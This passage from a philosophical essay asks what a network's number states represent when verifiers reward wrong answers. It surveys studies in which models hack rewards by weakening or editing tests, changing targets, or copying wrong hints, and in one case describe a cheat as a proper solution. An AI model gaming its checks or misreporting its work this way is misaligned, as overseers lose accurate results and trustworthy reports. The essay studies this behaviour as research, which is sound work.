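The single-route network is a harder case for this theory. Training reinforced p2 as a response to the seven pairs that total 2, and also to 3 + 3. If the function covers every response that training reinforced, p2 represents "a total of 2, or the pair 3 and 3", an ugly content on which p2 is never wrong. Second-order resemblance supports the simpler content "a total of 2", because p2 lies between p1 and p3. On that content, the network misrepresents 3 + 3. But resemblance supplements functions in this theory, and it isn't clear that it can overrule a function that training so plainly established.

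For pairs left out of training, resemblance only has to extend the functions. The network has learned to respond to 5 and 2 by going back two places from p5, and the same arrangement takes it from p2 to p4 for 2 and 5. So p4 correctly represents the result of subtraction on the ring. But the same 28 responses could also be extended as distances, which is the difficulty discussed earlier. After the leak, training favours a state that responds to the attached numeral, and that state represents the numeral. The idle circle has no new function, though it may keep an old one.

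The worry that numbers don't cause anything is more pressing for a causal theory made for cases like colours and toads. A defender can reply that a pair of numerals can be a cause, and that having a total of 6 is a property of the pair. But it is hard to say which property of the numerals themselves makes the network respond without describing that property by adding.

### What keeps a signal in use?

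If we leave out structure and look only at success, we can measure content more exactly. Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao (2018) do this for simple signalling systems, in which a sender observes the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signal. They compare informational content, which concerns how much a signal changes the probabilities of different states of the world, with functional content, which concerns how far each state helps to keep the signal in use.

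The information a signal carries can differ sharply from its functional content when signals deceive. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that approach, so for those males the flash carries information about predators as well as mates. But males keep responding to the flash because it has often enough come from a mate. Its functional content is therefore that there is a mate, which is false when the flash comes from a predator.

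The standard measure of informational content, which Brian Skyrms developed for signals, compares the probability of a state s once the signal m has occurred with its probability before:

I(s, m) = log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

For functional content, a simplified measure for a single learner will do, although it leaves out the separate interests of sender and receiver that the three philosophers' definition covers. Let G(s, m) be what the learner gains by its response to m when s holds, counted as zero if it gains nothing. The share of the signal's total gain that comes from s is then

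F(s, m) = P(s | m) · G(s, m) / Σ P(s′ | m) · G(s′, m),

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might hold.

One example is the plain adder's pattern p6. Seven of the 49 problems have a total of 6, and the key has the right entry for all of them except 3 + 3, for which it lists 2. The figures below assume that all problems are equally likely.

| Situation | Probability before p6 | Probability given p6 | Informational content | Share of the gain |
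|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 6 and the key lists 6 | 6/49 | 6/7 | 2.81 bits | 1 |
| The total is 6 and the key lists 2 | 1/49 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits | 0 |

The pattern makes each situation seven times more likely, so the informational content is the same for both. But the network has earned rewards for printing 6 only in the first, so the functional content of p6 is that the total is 6 and the key lists 6. For 3 + 3, the key doesn't list 6, so p6 is false.

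We can't tell from these rewards whether the total or the key matters, because the two agreed whenever p6 was rewarded. The single-route network provides a better test. Its p2 occurs for the seven pairs that total 2 and for 3 + 3, and if none of the key's other errors involves 2, it is rewarded on all eight. Seven eighths of the gain comes from the pairs that total 2, and one eighth from 3 + 3, which totals 6. The key lists 2 for all eight, so the situations that keep p2 in use share the key's entry but not the total.

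The measure gives sensible results on two of the other cases. Under the verifier that accepts one more than the total, p4 always occurs when the total is 3 and the accepted answer is 4. This combination produces the whole gain, so p4 is correct. After the leak, no response depends on the circle, so the gain is zero everywhere. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which is a reasonable result because the circle has no functional content.

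The pairs left out of training are harder to assess. Three trained pairs led to p4 (4 and 0, 5 and 1, and 6 and 2), and for each of them both the distance and the result of subtraction were 4. For 2 and 5, only subtraction gives 4. So p4 is true if the relevant state is "subtraction gives 4", but false if it is "the distance is 4" or "both are 4". The measure can't assign shares without a list of possible states, which it doesn't provide. One could reply that the list should include only differences that affect the gain, but in training no difference between subtraction and distance ever affected it.

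Functional content also doesn't depend on how the patterns are arranged. If we scattered p0 to p6 at random and rewired the network to give the same answers, every number in these calculations would stay the same. That isn't a problem for a theory of simple signals, since two fireflies' flashes need not form a system. But when a network can answer problems it hasn't seen because its patterns lie on a circle, functional content leaves out the arrangement that explains this ability.

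### Content as a gloss

On all these theories, there is a fact about what p6 represents, even if the fact is sometimes vague. Frances Egan doubts that this is true of the most familiar kind of content. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she introduces her subject with a device that adds. Some of its physical states cause others. We can map the causes to pairs of numbers and the effects to their sums, and because this mapping holds generally, the device computes addition.

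Egan treats this mathematical description as an essential part of a theory of how the device works, but she calls descriptions in terms of the ordinary world a gloss. For example, we may say that the device's states represent prices if it is part of a shop till, or temperatures if it is part of a thermostat. A gloss helps us see how a computation contributes to an ability that interests us, and the right gloss depends partly on that interest and partly on the device's surroundings.

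This leaves much less room for conflict between structure and reward. A mathematics teacher who wants to know why the network with an override gets 3 + 3 wrong will say that its circle represents the total and that a later component replaces it. An engineer who wants to know why the network earns 49 rewards may describe the same circle as a first estimate of the accepted answer. Neither description is more correct than the other, just as a till's states are no more about pounds than about apples.

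Scientists' practice gives the view some support. Baker and colleagues reach a similarly relaxed conclusion, though about different uses of the word "representation" rather than different contents. They distinguish information that would be useful for a task, information in a format that later processing could use, and information that the system does use. The idle circle after a leak fits the first two descriptions but not the third. They say that whether a state like that counts as a representation may depend on who is asking, or why.

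The objection to Egan's view is that it seems to make content too easy to assign. People who study reward hacking want to know whether a network contains the right total, and they expect the answer to depend on the network, not on their own interests. Egan can accept much of this. In the network with an override, the circle computes addition on all 49 problems, and another component changes the result on five. The single-route network contains no such computation. These are facts about the networks, and they determine whether anyone could recover the right total from the circle. The gloss adds only that the circle is "about" the total or "about" the key.

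I think this reply works well for the override and less well for the verifier that accepts answers one too high. In the verifier case, both a + b + 1 and a + b fit the circle perfectly, depending on the labels. If the mathematical description is the part of the theory that doesn't depend on our interests, something in the network ought to determine which one is correct. Nothing does if the network only prints answers. Egan might say that the meaning of the input and output numerals settles the labels, but that meaning comes from the people who use them.

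### The theories side by side

The table shows what each theory implies for the ring network when reward is the standard of success. The entries for the other theories, like those for varitel semantics, are derived from their general principles, because none of the philosophers discusses a network of this kind.

| Theory | Verifier accepts the total plus one | Key with five errors | Leaked answer | Pairs that training left out |
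|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varitel semantics | p4 is correct for 1 + 2 if printing is its only use | Plain adder is wrong about the key; override network's circle is right about the total; single route is right about the key | Idle circle represents nothing; copied state represents the accepted answer | Indeterminate, with some support for subtraction |
| Cummins: structure fixes content, function fixes the target | Correct if the target is the accepted answer, wrong if it is the total | Depends on the target in all three networks | Idle circle still represents sums | Wrong if the target is distance |
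| Millikan, on Shea's interpretation | Correct | Circle represents the key's answer, and is right only in the single route | Idle circle represents nothing | Wrong, if the verifier would accept 3 |
| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski: success varies with the match | Two labelings tie | Key wins in the plain adder and the single route; tie in the override network | Match with addition plays no part | Subtraction and distance tie |
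| Neander: causes, with second-order resemblance | Correct about the total | Right about the total in the plain adder and the override network; unclear in the single route | Copied state represents the attached numeral | Probably correct about subtraction |
| Functional content | Correct | p6 is false for 3 + 3; single route's p2 is right about the key | No functional content for the circle | Depends on which states are on the list |
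| Egan: content as a gloss | Two mathematical descriptions fit | Total or key, depending on the question | Circle computes sums that nothing uses | Subtraction on the ring; calling it a mistake about distance is a gloss |

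## What happens inside networks when a verifier rewards wrong answers?

Most entries in the table depend on whether a network's number structure survives training, whether it still affects the answers, and whether the network reaches its output by one route or two. A trained model's answers alone can't settle these questions. Some researchers have trained models with verifiers that accept wrong answers, and others have looked for right answers inside models that give wrong ones. The few who have done both studied logic puzzles and programs, not sums.

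### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a faulty answer key for sums. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, were trained on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. With a sound verifier, their accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. In another version, the verifier also accepted wrong answers within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, for instance, 75 would earn the reward here. By about the fiftieth training step, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, so the rewards no longer separated better answers from worse ones, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the sound verifier.

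None of the ring network's cases is quite like this, because the right total still earned the reward and the verifier only removed the reason to be exact. If success determines content, the models' number states would only need to match the totals roughly.

The researchers next halved the range of accepted wrong answers, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right one. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers but did more harm, especially to OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range pushes a model towards overestimating or underestimating. This verifier is similar to the one that accepts only the total plus one, except that it also accepts the right total. The experiment tracked answers and rewards, so we can't tell whether any such push changed the models' number states or a later step.

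In another version, the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and then did the sum, mostly correctly. When the word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result (−33.054 in the example above), and accuracy fell almost to zero. In both cases the reward no longer depended on the total, much as after a leaked answer. But the models trained with "Certainly" apparently still used their arithmetic to produce the number they printed. A number structure can therefore drive the answers without affecting the rewards, which doesn't happen in the ring network with a leaked answer.

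*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines some numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its answer in one file, and a test in another file determines the reward. The model can change both files. A separate check, which the researchers kept out of training, compares the answer with the original problem to show whether the model solved it.

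Only two of eight models learned to cheat when the researchers trained them directly on this reward. The researchers then retrained the models that had not cheated, first on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After that, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it gave its most probable response, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never did. As cheating spread, the models' real performance on the game got worse.

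Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by weakening the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from rewards alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. This difference matters for the theories. If a model weakens the test, no sum affects its reward, so its number states play no part in earning it, like the ring network's circle after the leak. But a model that changes the target from 22 to 15 and answers 3 + 5 + 7 gets the reward only because those numbers add up to 15. Both models earn rewards they shouldn't, but only the second gives us a reason to say that its number states represent totals. Khalifa and colleagues studied the models' behaviour, so these claims about their internal states are predictions.

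*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a purer case of copying. The task is to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checks only the last two digits. Suppose the rules turn 1 into 4 and 2 into 7. The right answer for 1221 is 4774, but the verifier would also accept 9974. Each prompt includes a hint like 9974, with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the small model Qwen2-0.5B earned the reward on 99.4% of test problems but was right on 2.2%. The model copies the wrong answer from the prompt, and the faulty verifier accepts it.

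The study also proves that no method using only the training record can identify which accepted answers were wrong, even if the record includes every prompt, response and reward, and the model's weights. The record would look the same whichever accepted answers were correct. When researchers separately checked whether accepted answers were correct and used the results to adjust training, accuracy reached 97.2%. Checking only a quarter of accepted answers gave 95.2%.

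The proof concerns correctness, but the rewards can also fail to determine what a state represents, as they did for the ring network. Researchers can still learn more by comparing a network's states with arithmetic, because the verifier didn't supply that information.

Whether training creates a hack or only makes an existing one more common bears on the number of routes. A network with an override needs a component that produces the wrong answers, and that component must either exist before training or develop during it. Helff and colleagues tested for a hack by renaming the trains in their puzzles. The rule that trains with red cars go east still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names and directions doesn't. They then trained two copies of the same model with different verifiers. When the verifier checked only the original trains, lists began to appear partway through training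 and became more common. This didn't happen when the verifier also required answers to work after renaming. The case resembles that of the pairs that training left out, because a list and a rule agree on every train that the first verifier checks.

In that experiment, the flaw in the verifier caused the hack to spread. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a different pattern with programming tasks. Two otherwise identical copies of a model were trained, one rewarded using about three tests per task and the other using about 105. The smaller test sets accept the same wrong program every time, so they resemble an answer key with scattered errors. Nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real mistakes. But the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same ones. On new tasks, the two copies ended 0.20 percentage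 points apart.

Zhang concludes that selection of existing mistakes fits the results better than the learning of new ones, and limits the claim to small models and 400 training steps. If this holds for sums, a faulty answer key may only make the network more likely to print a wrong answer that it already printed sometimes, without building a separate component for it. A network could then have two competing answers from the start, with training changing which one it usually prints.

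### What survives the training

Rewards change a network even when the verifier is sound, so it helps to know how much. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, at 13 points during reinforcement learning on school maths problems. They planted mistakes in its worked solutions and trained probes to detect them from its activations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example with a mistake above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing. For mistakes such as adding three to a number, scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 points, and the differences were within measurement error.

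The activations did change at the final answer, where a probe could tell early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93. At the reasoning steps, the probe did hardly better than chance. The share of problems the model solved on its first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the output more than the arithmetic behind it.

Their first measurement came 200 steps into training, however, and earlier changes may matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in one training run, about 86% of the total strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps, when the model was mostly learning the required format. The study also found 29 problems that a maths model got wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could already solve all 29 before training if it had 64 attempts at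 each. Removing a small set of features related to arithmetic substantially reduced accuracy, so the answers did depend on them.

These two studies suggest that number structure should survive ordinary training with rewards. They don't show that it would survive rewards for wrong sums, because rewards for right answers don't push a network to lose it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a model that was rewarded for wrong answers, though on logic puzzles rather than sums. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. For example, if the facts are A and B, and the rules are "A and B give C" and "C gives D", then D follows. If the second rule were "E gives D", D wouldn't follow.

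The model could answer that the goal follows and give a proof, or answer that it doesn't and list everything that does follow. A program checked the proofs and lists, but the researchers deliberately gave a fixed reward for answering that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. When the goal doesn't follow, this wrong answer always earns the fixed reward, while the right answer earns a reward only if the list is correct. One starting model, based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, produced a correct list 77% of the time. If a correct list earns 1, the right answer earns 0.77 on average, so the wrong answer has the advantage when its fixed reward is above 0.77.

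When the wrong answer had a large enough advantage, the model learned to say that nearly every goal follows. Bottman and Oblomkov took a probe they had fitted to the activations before this training and applied it to ten models that had collapsed in this way. The probe gives each puzzle a score, and a positive score means it classifies the goal as following. In these models, a random puzzle whose goal follows still scored above a random puzzle whose goal doesn't 92% to 99% of the time. But with its original cutoff of zero, the probe now misclassified 55% to 98% of the goals that don't follow.

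Suppose that before training, two puzzles whose goals don't follow scored −3 and −2, and two whose goals do follow scored 4 and 5. Afterwards, the scores might be 1 and 2 for the first pair and 6 and 7 for the second. The order is the same, so a new cutoff of 4 separates the pairs perfectly, but the old cutoff puts all four on the same side. (These scores are invented to show the pattern.)

This partly resembles the relabeling of the ring network. The relation between the states survived while their positions moved, so someone using the old labels would misread them. Bottman and Oblomkov take the surviving separation to show that the collapsed models still represent the truth. I think this is plausible, but the states may instead have changed their content. With the old cutoff, the probe agrees with the answers the models now give and are rewarded for.

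The model can't be using the difference between goals that follow and goals that don't to decide what to answer, since it now gives the same answer either way. It could be using the difference to write proofs, because a valid proof still gets a higher reward when the goal does follow, but we can't tell from the probe scores. Two groups of scores along a line are a much simpler structure than a ring of seven patterns or a helix, so the result doesn't settle whether a full number structure would survive.

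### Right answers behind wrong ones

Language models often make mistakes in sums without any faulty reward, and these mistakes show what probes can and can't establish. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471. They looked at its activations just before it answered 800 of these sums, half of them wrongly. Because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time and made most of its mistakes in the first digit, they trained probes to predict that digit.

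One set of probes learned to predict the digit that the model was about to print, and another learned to predict the first digit of the true total. Both reached over 90% accuracy in the later layers. Some of the probes were circular, meaning they read a digit from the angle of a point on a plane. These did about as well as more flexible probes, while a probe that looked for digits along a straight line did poorly at every layer. The digits apparently lay around a circle, so a researcher who tried only the straight-line probe might have concluded that the network didn't encode them.

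The activations contain the two numbers in the problem, so a probe that reads the true total might have learned to add them instead of reading something the model worked out. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained further probes on layer 5, where they could read each digit of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes for the total were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded at this layer too. They succeeded only in much later layers, which suggests that they depend on something the model works out after layer 5.

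The control leaves a middle possibility open. The true answer to 327 + 471 is 798. Suppose the model has only a rough total of about 800 and prints a number beginning with 8. A probe trained on true answers might learn to correct the typical errors in the model's rough totals, and so read 7. Sun and colleagues prefer a similar reading, in which the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result. In that case, no state in the model has the content that the total begins with 7, although someone with the right probe can work it out from the activations.

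A second difficulty is that both the true digit and the printed one can be decoded from the same activations. If decoding were enough to determine content, the activations would represent both, and we would again face the problem that one state carries information about many things. Sun and colleagues do show that the difference between the two readings is useful. Probes could predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model's first digit would be right. In longer problems, asking the model to redo the steps a probe flagged corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without spoiling any right ones.

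Even when a network clearly contains the right value, something other than an override may explain its wrong answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a value to one name, assign a value to another much later, and then ask for the first. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a probe could still find the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Repeating the right value shortly before the question raised the model's score from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400 in one of the harder settings. No reward had trained this model to give the wrong value. The model contained the right value but failed to use it in the answer. If a hacked network contains 13 but prints 14, we would have to rule out the same kind of fault before attributing the 14 to a component produced by reward training.

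Earlier work by Mallen and colleagues comes closer to an override. They trained models to add wrongly when a particular cue appeared in the prompt and correctly when it didn't. Probes fitted to prompts without the cue could often still recover the right answer when the cue was present. Because the same model adds correctly without the cue, it must retain a way of doing so. But these models were trained on both right and wrong answers, with the cue marking which was which, whereas a faulty answer key normally provides no cue except the problem itself.

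These probe results don't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Showing that takes an intervention, as it did for ordinary addition, and here the test must also include problems the network gets wrong. If the right total and the printed answer always agree, an intervention that changes one will change the other, and the result won't show which of them the state is about.

### One route or two?

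Different parts of a network can work on the same sum without one overriding another. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether worked solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16" were valid. They traced which connections affected the models' verdicts and found that the models checked solutions mostly in the middle layers and worked out sums mostly in higher ones. The models therefore checked an answer before they had fully worked out the correct one. Much of the checking depended on attention heads that check whether the numerals in a solution match on the surface.

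When the researchers copied activations from higher layers into lower ones, the models got much better at detecting mistakes. The network therefore computed the information needed for a good check, but too late to use it. Probes for mistakes may also mislead, because a probe that separates good solutions from bad ones may be detecting a mismatch between two numerals rather than a wrong total.

The best evidence that networks have separate states for the right answer and the rewarded one comes from programming. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on a deliberately incomplete set of tests and used a complete set to check whether the programs worked. For their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and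 then fell to 0.12.

At various points during training, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved its task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how a program might pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored its replies. The model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at finding ways to exploit the difference between the two. All three improved before cheating became frequent. In one task, the model used a cheat at step 40 and wrote that it was a proper solution. By step 140, it used the same cheat and wrote that the cheat didn't solve the problem but would pass.

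For each of the three abilities, the researchers then subtracted the average activation for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring ones to get a direction. Removing all three directions made the model cheat less and left its ability to write correct programs largely intact. As with the override network's two components, the states that supported cheating could be removed without much damage to those that supported the proper solution.

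The comparison has limits. The labels come from what the model wrote about programs it was shown, so the directions may partly reflect what it was about to write. The intervention on cheating reduces this worry because it shows that the directions affect more than the model's replies to questions. But removing three directions together doesn't show that any one of them has a particular content. A direction for predicting what a test will accept also differs from a stored list of wrong answers.

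The study also found that the model kept its ability to exploit the tests after cheating declined. When the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests, the model cheated less but still scored highly on the questions about gaps. When they brought the flawed reward back, cheating returned quickly. A second route can therefore remain available even when the current reward does not favor it.

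Doshi and colleagues' small networks also had a removable part that produced the wrong answers, but those networks were trained without rewards. So there is evidence for two routes in arithmetic learned without rewards and in programming learned with rewards, but not in arithmetic when wrong sums are rewarded.

### An experiment that would settle it

No study appears to have measured a network's number structure before and after training that rewards wrong sums, though a recent one may exist. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained models with random rewards and compared the probabilities of the numerals in their answers before and after, including on a set of ten-step calculations. But these probabilities describe the models' output rather than their internal number structure, and random rewards don't favour any particular wrong answer.

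The experiment could use a model whose number structure is already well understood, such as Llama3.1-8B or GPT-J, and the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers would train four copies for the same number of steps:

- The first copy has a sound key.
- The second has a verifier that accepts only the total plus one.
- The third has a key with scattered errors in 5% of its entries, including 14 for 6 + 7.
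- The fourth has the same faulty key, with its answer attached to every problem.

The copy with the sound key shows what reward training changes even when wrong answers aren't rewarded. The researchers would need to run each copy several times, because Bottman and Oblomkov found that runs with the same settings could end differently. They should also save the model often during the first 50 steps.

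A model can be rewarded only for answers it sometimes gives. If it prints 14 for 6 + 7 once in a hundred attempts, the chance that 64 attempts include at least one 14 is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If it does so once in a thousand, the chance is about 6%. The scattered errors should therefore be wrong answers the model already gives occasionally. To get it to answer with the total plus one, the researchers might first have to train it on a few examples, as happened by accident in *Countdown-Code*. In that case they should measure its number structure again before the rewards begin.

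They would fit the helix to the number states before training. After training, they would read the states with the old fit and also make a new one. If only the new fit works, the structure has survived but moved, as the scores did in the logic puzzles. If neither works, the structure has either disappeared or taken a different shape.

The next step is to test whether the structure still drives the answers. Researchers could take the part of the network's state for 8 + 12 that the helix describes, which stands for a total of 20, and substitute it for the same part on another problem. The table gives the expected results for 6 + 7, where the answer key wrongly lists 14, and for 3 + 4, where the key is right.

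| Network | Old fit's reading for 6 + 7 | Answer to 6 + 7 with the state for 20 | Answer to 3 + 4 with the state for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder with override | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Single route | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Copies the attached answer | 13, if the structure survives | 14 | 7 |

The result for 6 + 7 can't distinguish an override from copying, but the answer to 3 + 4 can. This assumes that an override depends on the pair of numbers and not on the total. In some small networks trained on wrong answers, two routes instead add their effects together at the output. If that happens here, the result for 6 + 7 may be a mixture, and the researchers would have to compare the probabilities of 14 and 20, not just the printed answers.

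When the verifier accepts the total plus one, exchanging states within the trained network can't show whether a late step adds one to the total or the states themselves have moved up by one. The state for 20 leads to 21 in both cases, since a state for 20 that has moved sits where the state for 21 used to be. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to insert the state for 20 stored before this training. The network should then print 21 if a late step adds one, and 20 if the states have moved. This test takes its labels from the earlier states, so a philosopher who thinks that earlier training doesn't count can still relabel the trained network and find no error in it.

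A question such as "Is 6 + 7 more than 13?" would be a test that doesn't rely on the earlier states. If the network adds the extra one only when it prints a sum, it should still answer no. If it answers yes, the change has spread to a second use of the total, which the verifier never rewarded.
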